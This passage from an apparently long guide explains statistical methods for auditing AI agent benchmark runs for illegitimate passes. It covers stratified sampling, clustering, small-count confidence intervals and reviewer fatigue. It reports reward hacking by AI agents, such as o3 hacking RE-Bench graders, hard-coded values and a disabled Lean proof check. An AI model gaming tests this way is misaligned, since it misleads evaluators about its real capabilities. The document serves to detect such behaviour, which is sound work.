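where N is the number of runs in the stratum, n is the number that reviewers read, and p is the illegitimate share they found. The factor 1 − n/N shrinks to zero as reviewers approach the end of the stratum, since a stratum that they have read completely has no sampling error left.

Flagged: 100² × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 59 = 12.7

Unflagged: 900² × 0.9 × 0.0222 × 0.9778 / 89 = 178.0

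The total variance is 190.7, so the standard error is 13.8 of the 1,000 runs, or about 1.4 percentage points. The unflagged stratum accounts for 93% of the variance. A simple random sample would need about 310 runs to be as precise.

The estimate still depends heavily on the two illegitimate runs found in the unflagged stratum. It would be 8.5% if reviewers had found one and 10.5% if they had found three. Finding one more or one fewer illegitimate run among the flagged runs would change it by less than 0.2 percentage points. With so few illegitimate runs found, the standard error is also rough, so the auditor should report an interval designed for small counts.

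### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of distortion partial verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test to only some patients, usually those with a positive screening result. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have the disease.

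If only the biopsied patients count, the scan appears to find 50 of 55 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 91%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it takes the proportion of verified patients with each scan result who have the disease and applies it to unverified patients with the same result. This gives 100 × 50/75 = 67 diseased patients with an abnormal scan and 400 × 5/40 = 50 with a normal one, so the scan's sensitivity is 67/117 = 57%.

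This calculation is the same as the stratified estimate, with the scan in place of the screen and the biopsy in place of the reviewer. It also gives the screen's sensitivity in the audit. The screen had flagged 45 of the 47 illegitimate runs that reviewers read, or 96%, but its weighted sensitivity is only 75/95, or 79%.

The correction works only if the flag alone determines a run's chance of selection. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that the share of correct results among positives and among negatives stays unbiased when selection depends only on the screening result, but not when it also depends on other information about the patient. A reviewer who picks the odd-looking runs from the unflagged ones breaks this condition. If colleagues have already found some hacks among the unflagged runs, the auditor can put those runs in a separate stratum before sampling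 and count each one once.

Cronin and Vickers found that the correction becomes unstable when the screen appears to miss very few cases. In their example, 40 patients with normal scans have biopsies, and the corrected sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if one of them has the disease instead of two. They also re-examined a real cervical cancer study of 435 women that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. Finding no illegitimate passes in a small sample of unflagged runs is similarly weak evidence that the screen catches them all.

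### How many runs to read in each stratum

In the worked example, the reviewers read 60 flagged and 90 unflagged runs. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, finds the split with the smallest standard error. It makes the number of runs from each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no label is the square root of p(1 − p):

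Flagged: 100 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 43.3

Unflagged: 900 × √(0.0222 × 0.9778) = 132.7

The flagged stratum gets 43.3/176.0 of the 150 runs, which rounds to 37, and the unflagged stratum gets the other 113. The table compares this allocation with other ways to choose 150 runs to read, assuming throughout that 75% of flagged runs and 2.2% of unflagged runs are illegitimate.

| Selection | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error |
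|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 15 | about 135 | 2.2 points |
| All flagged runs, then unflagged | 100 | 50 | 1.8 points |
| Equal numbers | 75 | 75 | 1.5 points |
| In proportion to stratum size | 15 | 135 | 1.5 points |
| The worked example | 60 | 90 | 1.4 points |
| Neyman allocation | 37 | 113 | 1.3 points |

Most of the improvement comes from stratifying by flag, and the exact split of readings between flagged and unflagged runs matters much less. An auditor who has already drawn a simple random sample can still divide it by flag and weight the two parts, which recovers most of the gain. Reading every flagged run leaves too few readings for the unflagged runs, where most of the uncertainty is.

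Neyman allocation requires the auditor to know the illegitimate shares before the audit has measured them. If the auditor expects 0.5% of the unflagged runs to be illegitimate, the formula gives 61 flagged and 89 unflagged runs, and at 5% it gives 27 and 123. If the auditor relies on a pilot sample with no illegitimate runs in the unflagged stratum, the estimated standard deviation there is zero and the formula assigns the stratum no readings. It is better to start from a cautious guess, such as 2% or 3%.

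The split can also account for reading time. The auditor divides each stratum's figure by the square root of the time one reading takes, following a formula in *Stratified Random Sampling*. If a flagged run takes 30 minutes to read and an unflagged one takes 10, the Neyman split takes just over 37 hours. With the adjusted split, reviewers could read 27 flagged and 143 unflagged runs in the same time, which would lower the standard error slightly, to 1.25 points.

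Stratifying helps more when the strata separate illegitimate from legitimate passes well. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of course notes, compares pairs of equally large strata. When 10% of one stratum and 90% of the other have the trait being counted, the estimate from a simple random sample has 2.78 times the variance of one from a stratified sample of the same size. With 40% and 60%, the ratio is only 1.04. A weak screen therefore doesn't harm a properly weighted estimate, but it saves little reading.

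Auditors can also base strata on things other than flags. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, its set of software tasks, possibly because the agent can see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Auditors could therefore group tasks by whether the agent can read the grader. The Accio Team checks automatically for high rewards after unusually little work. The team also describes tasks that can't be completed by permitted means because a required tool doesn't work, though agents can still pass them by reading a service's database directly. If auditors know of such a task, they should put its passes in a separate stratum and read all of them.

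### Several runs on the same task

The standard errors so far assume that runs are independent, but runs on the same task are often alike because they share the same loophole. METR saw o3 hack in every run it generated on one RE-Bench task, but in only 0.7% of runs across all HCAST tasks. These figures include failed hacks, but an auditor would still learn hardly more from ten runs on that RE-Bench task than from one or two.

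The Accio Team's audit of Occamy-1.0 is an even clearer case. Automatic detectors screened the trajectories, then each one was reviewed in the context of its task, and any that looked suspicious were reviewed again. The team confirmed a hack only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. It confirmed four hacks among 4,352 trajectories, all from repeated runs of the same task.

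All four hacks, 0.09% of the trajectories, came from a single task. Without that task, the audit would have confirmed none, and with twice as many runs of it, probably about eight. The Accio Team takes this concentration as a sign that the hacks arose from defects in the tasks and graders, not from strategic deception by the model. The hacks probably did require a defect, but a deceptive model would also succeed only where a task has a loophole, so the concentration does little to distinguish the two explanations.

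Survey researchers have the same difficulty with households. IHSN, an international network for household surveys, notes that neighbours tend to give similar answers, and advises survey planners to keep each cluster of households small. The loss of precision from clustering is called the design effect. When reviewers read m runs on each of a random selection of tasks,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

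where ρ (rho) measures how alike two runs on the same task are. At ρ = 0, runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and at ρ = 1 all runs on a task have the same label. If the false-pass rate is 10% and ρ is 0.6, then finding one illegitimate pass raises the chance that another pass on the same task is also illegitimate from 10% to 64% (0.10 + 0.6 × 0.90).

With five runs per task and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Dividing 200 by 3.4 gives 59, so the 200 runs carry about as much information as 59 runs, each on a different task. The table shows other ways to choose the 200 runs, assuming a false-pass rate of 10%.

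| Tasks | Runs per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 125 | 2.7 points |
| 40 | 5 | 3.4 | 59 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 10 | 6.4 | 31 | 5.4 points |

Auditors can estimate ρ by reading two runs per task. Suppose they read two runs on each of 100 tasks and find that both are illegitimate on 6 tasks, one on 8, and neither on 86. The false-pass rate is 20/200 = 10%. The two runs have the same label on 92 tasks, compared with 82 expected by chance. The calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa, with two runs in place of two reviewers: ρ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

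It is usually best to read one run on each of many tasks, although a second run on the same task takes less time because the reviewer already knows the task and its grader. Suppose studying a task takes 20 minutes and reading each run takes 10. In 40 hours, a reviewer can read one run on each of 80 tasks or five runs on each of 34 tasks. At ρ = 0.6, those 170 runs give as much information as about 50 independent runs, so the 80 single runs are better. At ρ = 0.2, the 170 runs are equivalent to about 94 independent runs, and two runs on each of 60 tasks are equivalent to 100.

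Reading one run per task also requires weights, because some tasks have more passes than others. In the earlier example of 600 passes, suppose all 60 illegitimate ones come from 12 tasks with five passes each, and the other 540 come from 168 other tasks. Reading one run from each task gives 12 illegitimate runs out of 180, or 6.7%. Weighting each run by the number of passes on its task gives 12 × 5 = 60 out of 600, the correct 10%. An auditor who can't cover every task can avoid these weights by selecting tasks with probability proportional to their number of passes, then reading one random pass from each selected task.

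The design effect also depends on which tasks the rate is meant to cover. The formula assumes the sampled tasks come from a much larger set. If the auditor only wants the rate for a benchmark with 180 passed tasks, and reads at least one pass from each, no task is left out by chance. The remaining sampling error comes from differences between runs on the same task and is small when ρ is high. If the auditor wants to estimate the rate for other tasks of the same kind, the 180 tasks are themselves a sample, and the error also has to include the differences between them.

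Clustering also affects the stratified estimate. If both illegitimate runs in the unflagged sample came from the same task, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than two, and the standard error of 1.4 points would be too small. The auditor should spread the readings over as many tasks as possible within each stratum, especially among the unflagged runs, where each run read represents ten.

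## Confidence intervals from small audits

Suppose reviewers read 50 passing runs, each on a different task and chosen at random from a long list, and find 3 illegitimate ones. The estimated false-pass rate is 6%, but another 50 runs from the same list might have included 1 or 6 illegitimate ones. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible rates. The formula in most textbooks works badly for counts this small, and better formulas take little extra work.

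### What a 95% interval claims

If many teams each drew a random sample from the same list and calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This percentage, called the coverage, describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people often mistake a confidence interval for a credible interval. A 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but it depends on a prior, an assumption made in advance about which rates are likely.

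Both kinds of interval account for sampling error, the chance variation in which runs are sampled, but not for mistakes in the labels. If the true rate is 12% and reviewers miss half of the illegitimate passes, a sample of 5,000 runs would give an estimate of about 6% and an interval of 5.4% to 6.7%.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

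p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n), where p̂ is the illegitimate share of the sample and n is the number of runs read. If 3 of 50 runs are illegitimate, the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 50) = 3.36 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%.

The Wald interval can have a negative lower limit, which is impossible for a rate. Raising that limit to zero doesn't fix the interval, because the upper limit is also too low. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed share, so a sample that happens to contain few illegitimate passes makes both the estimate and the standard error too small. If reviewers find none, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%.

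Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the Wald interval contains the true rate. When that rate is 0.5%, the coverage is 94.5% with 591 audited runs but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one illegitimate run, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their interval ends just above 0.5% with 591 runs, but with 592 it ends just below and so misses the true rate.

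Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected number of cases is at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still drop to about 87.5% under this rule, even in very large samples.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the Wald interval on simulated evaluations of language models, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Its coverage was 92.5% with 100 questions and lower with fewer. Coverage for the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval stayed close to 95% even in small samples.

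### Better intervals for small counts

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927, tests each possible rate in turn. It calculates the standard error from the rate under test and keeps the rate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. At a true rate of 16.2%, for example, the standard error for 50 runs is 5.2 points, and the observed 6% is 1.96 standard errors away, so 16.2% is the upper limit. Solving for both limits gives

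(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± (z√n / (n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

where x is the number of illegitimate runs found and z is 1.96. For 3 in 50:

Centre = (3 + 1.92) / (50 + 3.84) = 9.14%

Margin = (1.96 × 7.07 / 53.84) × √(0.0564 + 0.0192) = 7.08%

The interval is 2.1% to 16.2%. It extends further above the 6% estimate than below it because a small count is more compatible with a rate above the estimate than with a rate the same distance below.

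The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of finding 3 or fewer illegitimate runs among 50 is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of finding 3 or more is 2.5%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior equivalent to half an illegitimate run and half a legitimate one, adds the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution, here a beta distribution with parameters 3.5 and 47.5.

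| Interval | Limits for 3 in 50 |
|---|---|
| Wald | −0.6% to 12.6% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| Jeffreys | 1.7% to 15.2% |

The Wilson interval is a good default, since it needs only a calculator. For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys. Clopper-Pearson suits an audit that must guarantee at least 95% coverage, such as one used to decide whether a benchmark meets a contractual limit. Brown and colleagues consider it "wastefully conservative" for other purposes, because its actual coverage is often well above 95%.

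The Jeffreys method is useful when the result feeds into a further calculation or when someone wants a probability. In this example, it gives a probability of about 83% that the false-pass rate is below 10%.

Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to about 84% when the true rate is close to zero, near 0.18/n, or 0.35% for 50 runs. At that rate, the lower limit is too high in samples that contain a single illegitimate run. They suggest using 0.051/n as the lower limit for those samples, which reduces it from about 0.35% to 0.1% for 50 runs.

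The Python library SciPy can calculate all three:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

binomtest(3, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
binomtest(3, 50).proportion_ci(method="exact")  # Clopper-Pearson
beta(3.5, 47.5).interval(0.95)                  # Jeffreys
```

### When reviewers find nothing

If the false-pass rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all legitimate is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%:

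(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 0 in 50, the rule gives 6%, and the exact solution is 5.8%.

The rule is best known from medicine, through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

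The 5.8% limit is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher. For 0 in 50, the Wilson upper limit is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/53.84 = 7.1%. Auditors should state which kind of limit they use.

| Runs read, none illegitimate | Rule of three | Exact one-sided bound | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
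| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

If the 30 runs that a person upheld in the *Back to Basics* audit were randomly selected from the 1,235 that both graders had passed, the exact upper bound on the share of illegitimate passes is 9.5%, or about 117 of the 1,235.

Showing that the rate of illegitimate passes is below 1% takes about 300 readings with none found. Even a benchmark with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of meeting that standard.

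Bayesian intervals depend heavily on the prior when the count is zero. For 0 illegitimate passes in 50, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 4.9%, while a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives 7.0%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results, and recommends a prior that uses what is already known. An auditor could base that prior on earlier audits of similar tasks, but a skeptical reader may not accept it. Brown and colleagues keep the Jeffreys interval but replace its upper limit when the count is zero, which raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.1%.

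The rule of three also works poorly for comparisons. Suppose reviewers find no illegitimate passes among 50 runs from model A and one among 50 from model B. Comparing A's 6% upper bound with B's 2% estimate makes A look worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes this mixing of methods and adds that the rule becomes too pessimistic when several bounds are combined. If reviewers read 50 runs from each of four equally large groups and find no illegitimate passes, averaging the four exact upper bounds gives 5.8%, while pooling the 200 runs gives an upper bound of 1.5%.

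### An expert's second look at 30 runs

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes an expert re-check that shows how much an audit of 30 runs can establish. The runs came from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by human annotators. In 595 of them, the agent stopped by itself within its step limit, and the annotators had labelled 312 of these successful. The expert reviewed a random 30 of the highest-quality runs among the 312 and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen a mobile screenshot.

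The estimate is 8/30 = 27%, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 44%. Jeffreys gives almost the same limits, 13.5% to 44.1%, because the choice of formula matters less with 8 cases. The interval is too wide for correcting a benchmark score, but even at the lower limit, the expert would reject about one in seven of the approved runs in the group sampled.

The interval applies only to the runs judged "high quality", and the paper's appendix gives no criteria for that label. If these were the cleanest runs, the rate among the other approved runs could be higher.

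The expert also applied the paper's own guidelines for success, while the original annotators had followed different instructions. Some of the 8 rejections may come from a stricter rule rather than annotator mistakes. If a second expert had upheld 2 of the 8, the estimate would have been 20%. The interval doesn't account for this uncertainty.

### Reading most of a short list

The formulas so far assume that the sample is a small part of the list. When reviewers read a large part of the list, the auditor multiplies the variance by the finite population correction, 1 − n/N, as in the stratified calculation. The interval's width is then multiplied by the square root of this factor. Reading 10% of the list shortens the interval by only about 5%, but reading half shortens it by 29%.

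Suppose the 50 runs came from a list of only 60. Reviewers found 3 illegitimate runs and left 10 unread, so the total must be between 3 and 13. If 7 of the 60 were illegitimate, a random sample of 50 would include 3 or fewer of them only 1.1% of the time. If 6 were, this would happen 5.2% of the time. A 2.5% cutoff therefore excludes totals of 7 or more, giving an interval of 3 to 6 runs, or 5% to 10% of the list. This is much narrower than the 2.1% to 16.2% interval for a long list.

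This narrower interval describes only those 60 passes, and the correction doesn't apply to an estimate for future runs.

The correction also applies to groups of tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined how scores vary on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories. One sampling plan drew 40 tasks from 8 of the 10 repositories that had enough tasks. The uncorrected calculation predicted that scores would vary 24% more than with 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The corrected one predicted 4% less, which matched Qiu's measurement.

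An auditor can combine the correction with the Wilson formula by dividing the number of runs read by the unread share of the list and using the result as the sample size. The earlier stratified audit, which gave an estimate of 9.5%, covered 60 of the 100 flagged runs and 90 of the 900 unflagged ones, so the adjusted sample sizes are 60/0.4 = 150 and 90/0.9 = 100. With the observed shares of 75% and 2.2%, the Wilson limits are 67.5% to 81.2% for flagged runs and 0.6% to 7.3% for unflagged ones.

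To combine the strata, the auditor takes the distance from each share to its upper limit, multiplies it by the stratum's share of the list, and adds the two distances as squares:

Upper distance = √((0.1 × 6.2)² + (0.9 × 5.1)²) = 4.6 points

Lower distance = √((0.1 × 7.5)² + (0.9 × 1.6)²) = 1.6 points

The interval is 7.9% to 14.1%. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would have given 6.8% to 12.2%, which understates how many illegitimate passes the unflagged runs might contain.

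### Several runs on the same task

When the sample has several runs per task, the auditor can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The auditor has to resample whole tasks, because resampling single runs would treat runs on the same task as independent.

1. List the sampled tasks, each with all of its labelled runs.
2. Draw the same number of tasks from this list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
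3. Calculate the false-pass rate in the new set.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the rates, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

In the earlier example of 100 tasks with two runs each, the estimate was 10%. A Wilson interval that treats the 200 runs as independent is 6.6% to 14.9%, while the task-level bootstrap interval is 5.0% to 15.5%.

The bootstrap resamples only the tasks in the sample, so it fails when illegitimate passes come from very few of them. Suppose reviewers read five runs on each of 40 tasks and find five illegitimate passes, all on one task. More than a third of the resamples leave that task out, and the bootstrap interval is 0% to 7.5%. Counting tasks instead of runs gives 1 in 40, with a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 12.9%. The Wilson interval is the better choice here because the runs on each task all had the same label.

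Qiu tested a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories. The bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true benchmark score 91% of the time with 8 repositories, 53% with 2, and never with 1. Qiu recommends estimating the design effect from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by its square root. In an audit with few illegitimate passes, dividing the sample size by the design effect and using the Wilson formula is safer. In the example of 100 tasks, the design effect is 1.56, so the 200 runs count as 128 and the interval is 5.9% to 16.4%.

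### How many runs to read

For a single model, the sample size depends on how wide an interval the auditor can accept. If the expected false-pass rate is 10%, a margin of 5 percentage points on either side takes about 140 readings. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 550.

Comparing two models takes more. Suppose one has a false-pass rate of 5% and the other 10%. An audit with 80% power would detect the difference in 80% of repetitions, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference would exclude zero. The number of passes to read from each model is approximately

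n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 = 431

The 1.96 sets the confidence level, and the 0.84 sets the power. With 100 readings per model, the power would be about 27%, so the audit would probably find no clear difference even though one model's rate is twice the other's.

| False-pass rates to tell apart | Passes to read per model |
|---|---|
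| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |

These figures assume that runs are independent. If they aren't, the figures have to be multiplied by the design effect. With two runs per task and a design effect of 1.6, the 430 becomes about 690.

A comparison of two models should use an interval for the difference between their rates, because the models can differ clearly even if their separate intervals overlap. Suppose reviewers find 20 illegitimate passes among 400 for one model and 40 among 400 for the other. The Wilson intervals are 3.3% to 7.6% and 7.4% to 13.3%, which overlap slightly. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.0475/400 + 0.09/400) = 1.85 points. The Wald interval, which is acceptable with counts of 20 and 40, is 1.4 to 8.6 points and excludes zero. For smaller samples, Bowyer and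 colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference.

Auditors comparing two models can read fewer passes if they use tasks that both models passed, because a loophole in a task tends to affect both. If the correlation between the two models' labels is 0.4, distinguishing an illegitimate-pass rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 270 tasks, with one pass per model on each. The result may not hold for harder tasks that only one model passed.

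## Reviewer fatigue and the difficulty of finding rare cases

The intervals in the previous section don't account for the hacks that reviewers miss. Reviewers may get tired during a session, stop expecting hacks after a long series of legitimate runs, or face a run that is too long to read closely. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, a break helps a tired reviewer but doesn't solve the problem of long runs.

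### What is known about reading agent runs

No published study appears to have measured whether reviewers miss a larger share of illegitimate passes as a session goes on or when such passes are rare. Some papers do report how long annotators spend on each agent run. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on model judges, annotators took about 20 minutes per run on one benchmark and about 30 on another that involved code. In *TRAIL* (2025), which marks every error in a run, annotators took 30 to 40 minutes, and checks by other researchers brought the total to about two hours.

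A reviewer with 25 minutes cannot read a long trajectory in full and has to choose which parts to read. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, averaged 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute.

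Reviewers may also pick out different parts of the same run. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step where a failed run went wrong. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Finding where a failure began is probably harder than recognising a hack, and these figures don't show whether fatigue contributed. The evidence on why reviewers miss things comes from other fields and applies to audits only by analogy.

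### Expecting few hits

People often miss rare things even when they are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same result with road hazards, luggage and mammograms.

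This can matter even when more than 1% of passes are illegitimate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the single session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

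*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changes. In an audit, this would mean that a reviewer notices an odd line in the diff but decides it is probably harmless.

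The shift was larger in experiments that told observers after each image whether they had been right. Reviewers in an audit seldom learn whether they were right, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite effect in sorting tasks without feedback, where people widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer who hasn't seen a hack for days might begin to flag ordinary edits to test files.

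A particular kind of hack can be rare even if hacks in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has seen many hard-coded values may be similarly slow to notice the setting that turned off Lean's proof check.

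These effects may not be the same size in code review. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants took about three seconds to decide that a display contained no target, whereas a reviewer spends 25 minutes on a run and has to give reasons for the label. But the reviewer still decides when to stop looking, and someone who expects to find nothing will probably stop sooner.

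### Tiredness within a session

In early research on tiredness, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported in 1948 that people watching displays for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them as the watch went on, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. The decline was clear after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then.

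This evidence is weaker for audits because observers in those experiments could miss a signal by looking away, whereas a line of code stays on the screen. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on.

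Skimming a long log is closer to Mackworth's task than studying a one-line diff is, because each command is visible for only a moment. Tiredness may therefore do more harm when a reviewer skims. An auditor can check for signs of fatigue by recording when each review started and the run's position in the queue. If the queue was shuffled and reviewers flagged a smaller share of runs towards the end of each session, that would suggest they were missing more, although small counts make this hard to distinguish from chance.

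### The length of the material

The evidence closest to an audit comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position in this list affects what reviewers find. The 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files with two hidden defects, one in the first file and one in the last. For about half of the participants, those two files were swapped. One defect was an unchecked corner case that denied some customers a discount, and the other was a missing `break` statement that caused a wrong shipping charge.

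| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner case were 64% lower when its file came last, which made the chance of finding it 41% lower. The result for the missing `break` is unclear. The difference was 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 28, so file position could have had no effect or one as large as it had on the corner case.

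On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the corner case, so auditors can't rely on reviewers to notice the effect of file order themselves.

This all happened within a single short review, so long hours are not the only reason reviewers miss something near the end. Reviewers of passing runs do much the same work when they read a diff, but they know they are looking for hacks, whereas Fregnan and colleagues didn't tell their participants about the defects.

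Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real code changes. Files in first position were later involved in a bug fix 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files in position 30. The difference is small, and alphabetical order also affects what kind of file comes last. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any one file received a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held throughout, a file in a 12-file change would have 60% lower odds of a comment than one in a two-file change.

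Teams often quote fixed limits for the size and speed of a code review. One source is AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which presents a study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. The article recommends changes of about 200 lines, 400 at most, and a speed below 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, a 25-minute review covers about 200 lines.

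SmartBear measured how many defects reviewers found per line, but didn't know how many the code contained. A lower rate in large changes could mean that reviewers missed more or that those changes had fewer defects per line. Careful reviewers may also read more slowly, and if so, slowing down a careless one would help less than the figures suggest. Controlled research links larger and more complex changes to less effective review, but an auditor should treat 200 and 400 lines as a vendor's rules of thumb.

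### Queue order when comparing models

Suppose two models each have a true false-pass rate of 10%. A reviewer reads all of model A's runs first, with a sensitivity of 90%, and model B's runs last, when sensitivity has dropped to 70%. Ignoring false flags, the audit reports:

Model A: 10% × 0.90 = 9%

Model B: 10% × 0.70 = 7%

Reading more runs makes the false difference look more convincing. With 2,000 passes per model, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 0.3 to 3.7 points, which excludes zero even though the models have the same true rate. The reading order can also hide a real difference. If model B's true rate were 12.9%, both models would appear to have a rate of 9%.

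The auditor can prevent this by mixing the two models' runs in random order. Average sensitivity is then 80% for both, so both appear to have a rate of 8%. The audit still misses a fifth of illegitimate passes. Real differences shrink in proportion, so true rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 8% and 16%.

A single shuffle can leave more of one model's runs near the end of the queue by chance. Shuffling within small blocks, such as ten runs a day with five from each model, is safer. If reviewers read runs on the same task together to save time, the auditor can shuffle the tasks and then the models within each task.

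Hiding the models' names keeps reviewers from expecting more hacks from one of them. Reviewers may still miss a larger share of one model's hacks if its trajectories are longer or its hacks are subtler, and no queue order can correct for that.

### Breaks and shorter files

Session limits are easy to adopt, and vigilance research gives some reason to use them. A reviewer could take a ten-minute break after every two runs and stop after ten runs a day. Breaks should fall between runs, because a reviewer who stops in the middle may forget what the earlier steps showed. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, since nobody has tested them on agent runs. Rest probably does little to prevent misses that occur because reviewers expect illegitimate passes to be rare, and it doesn't help when a trajectory is too long to read in the time allowed.

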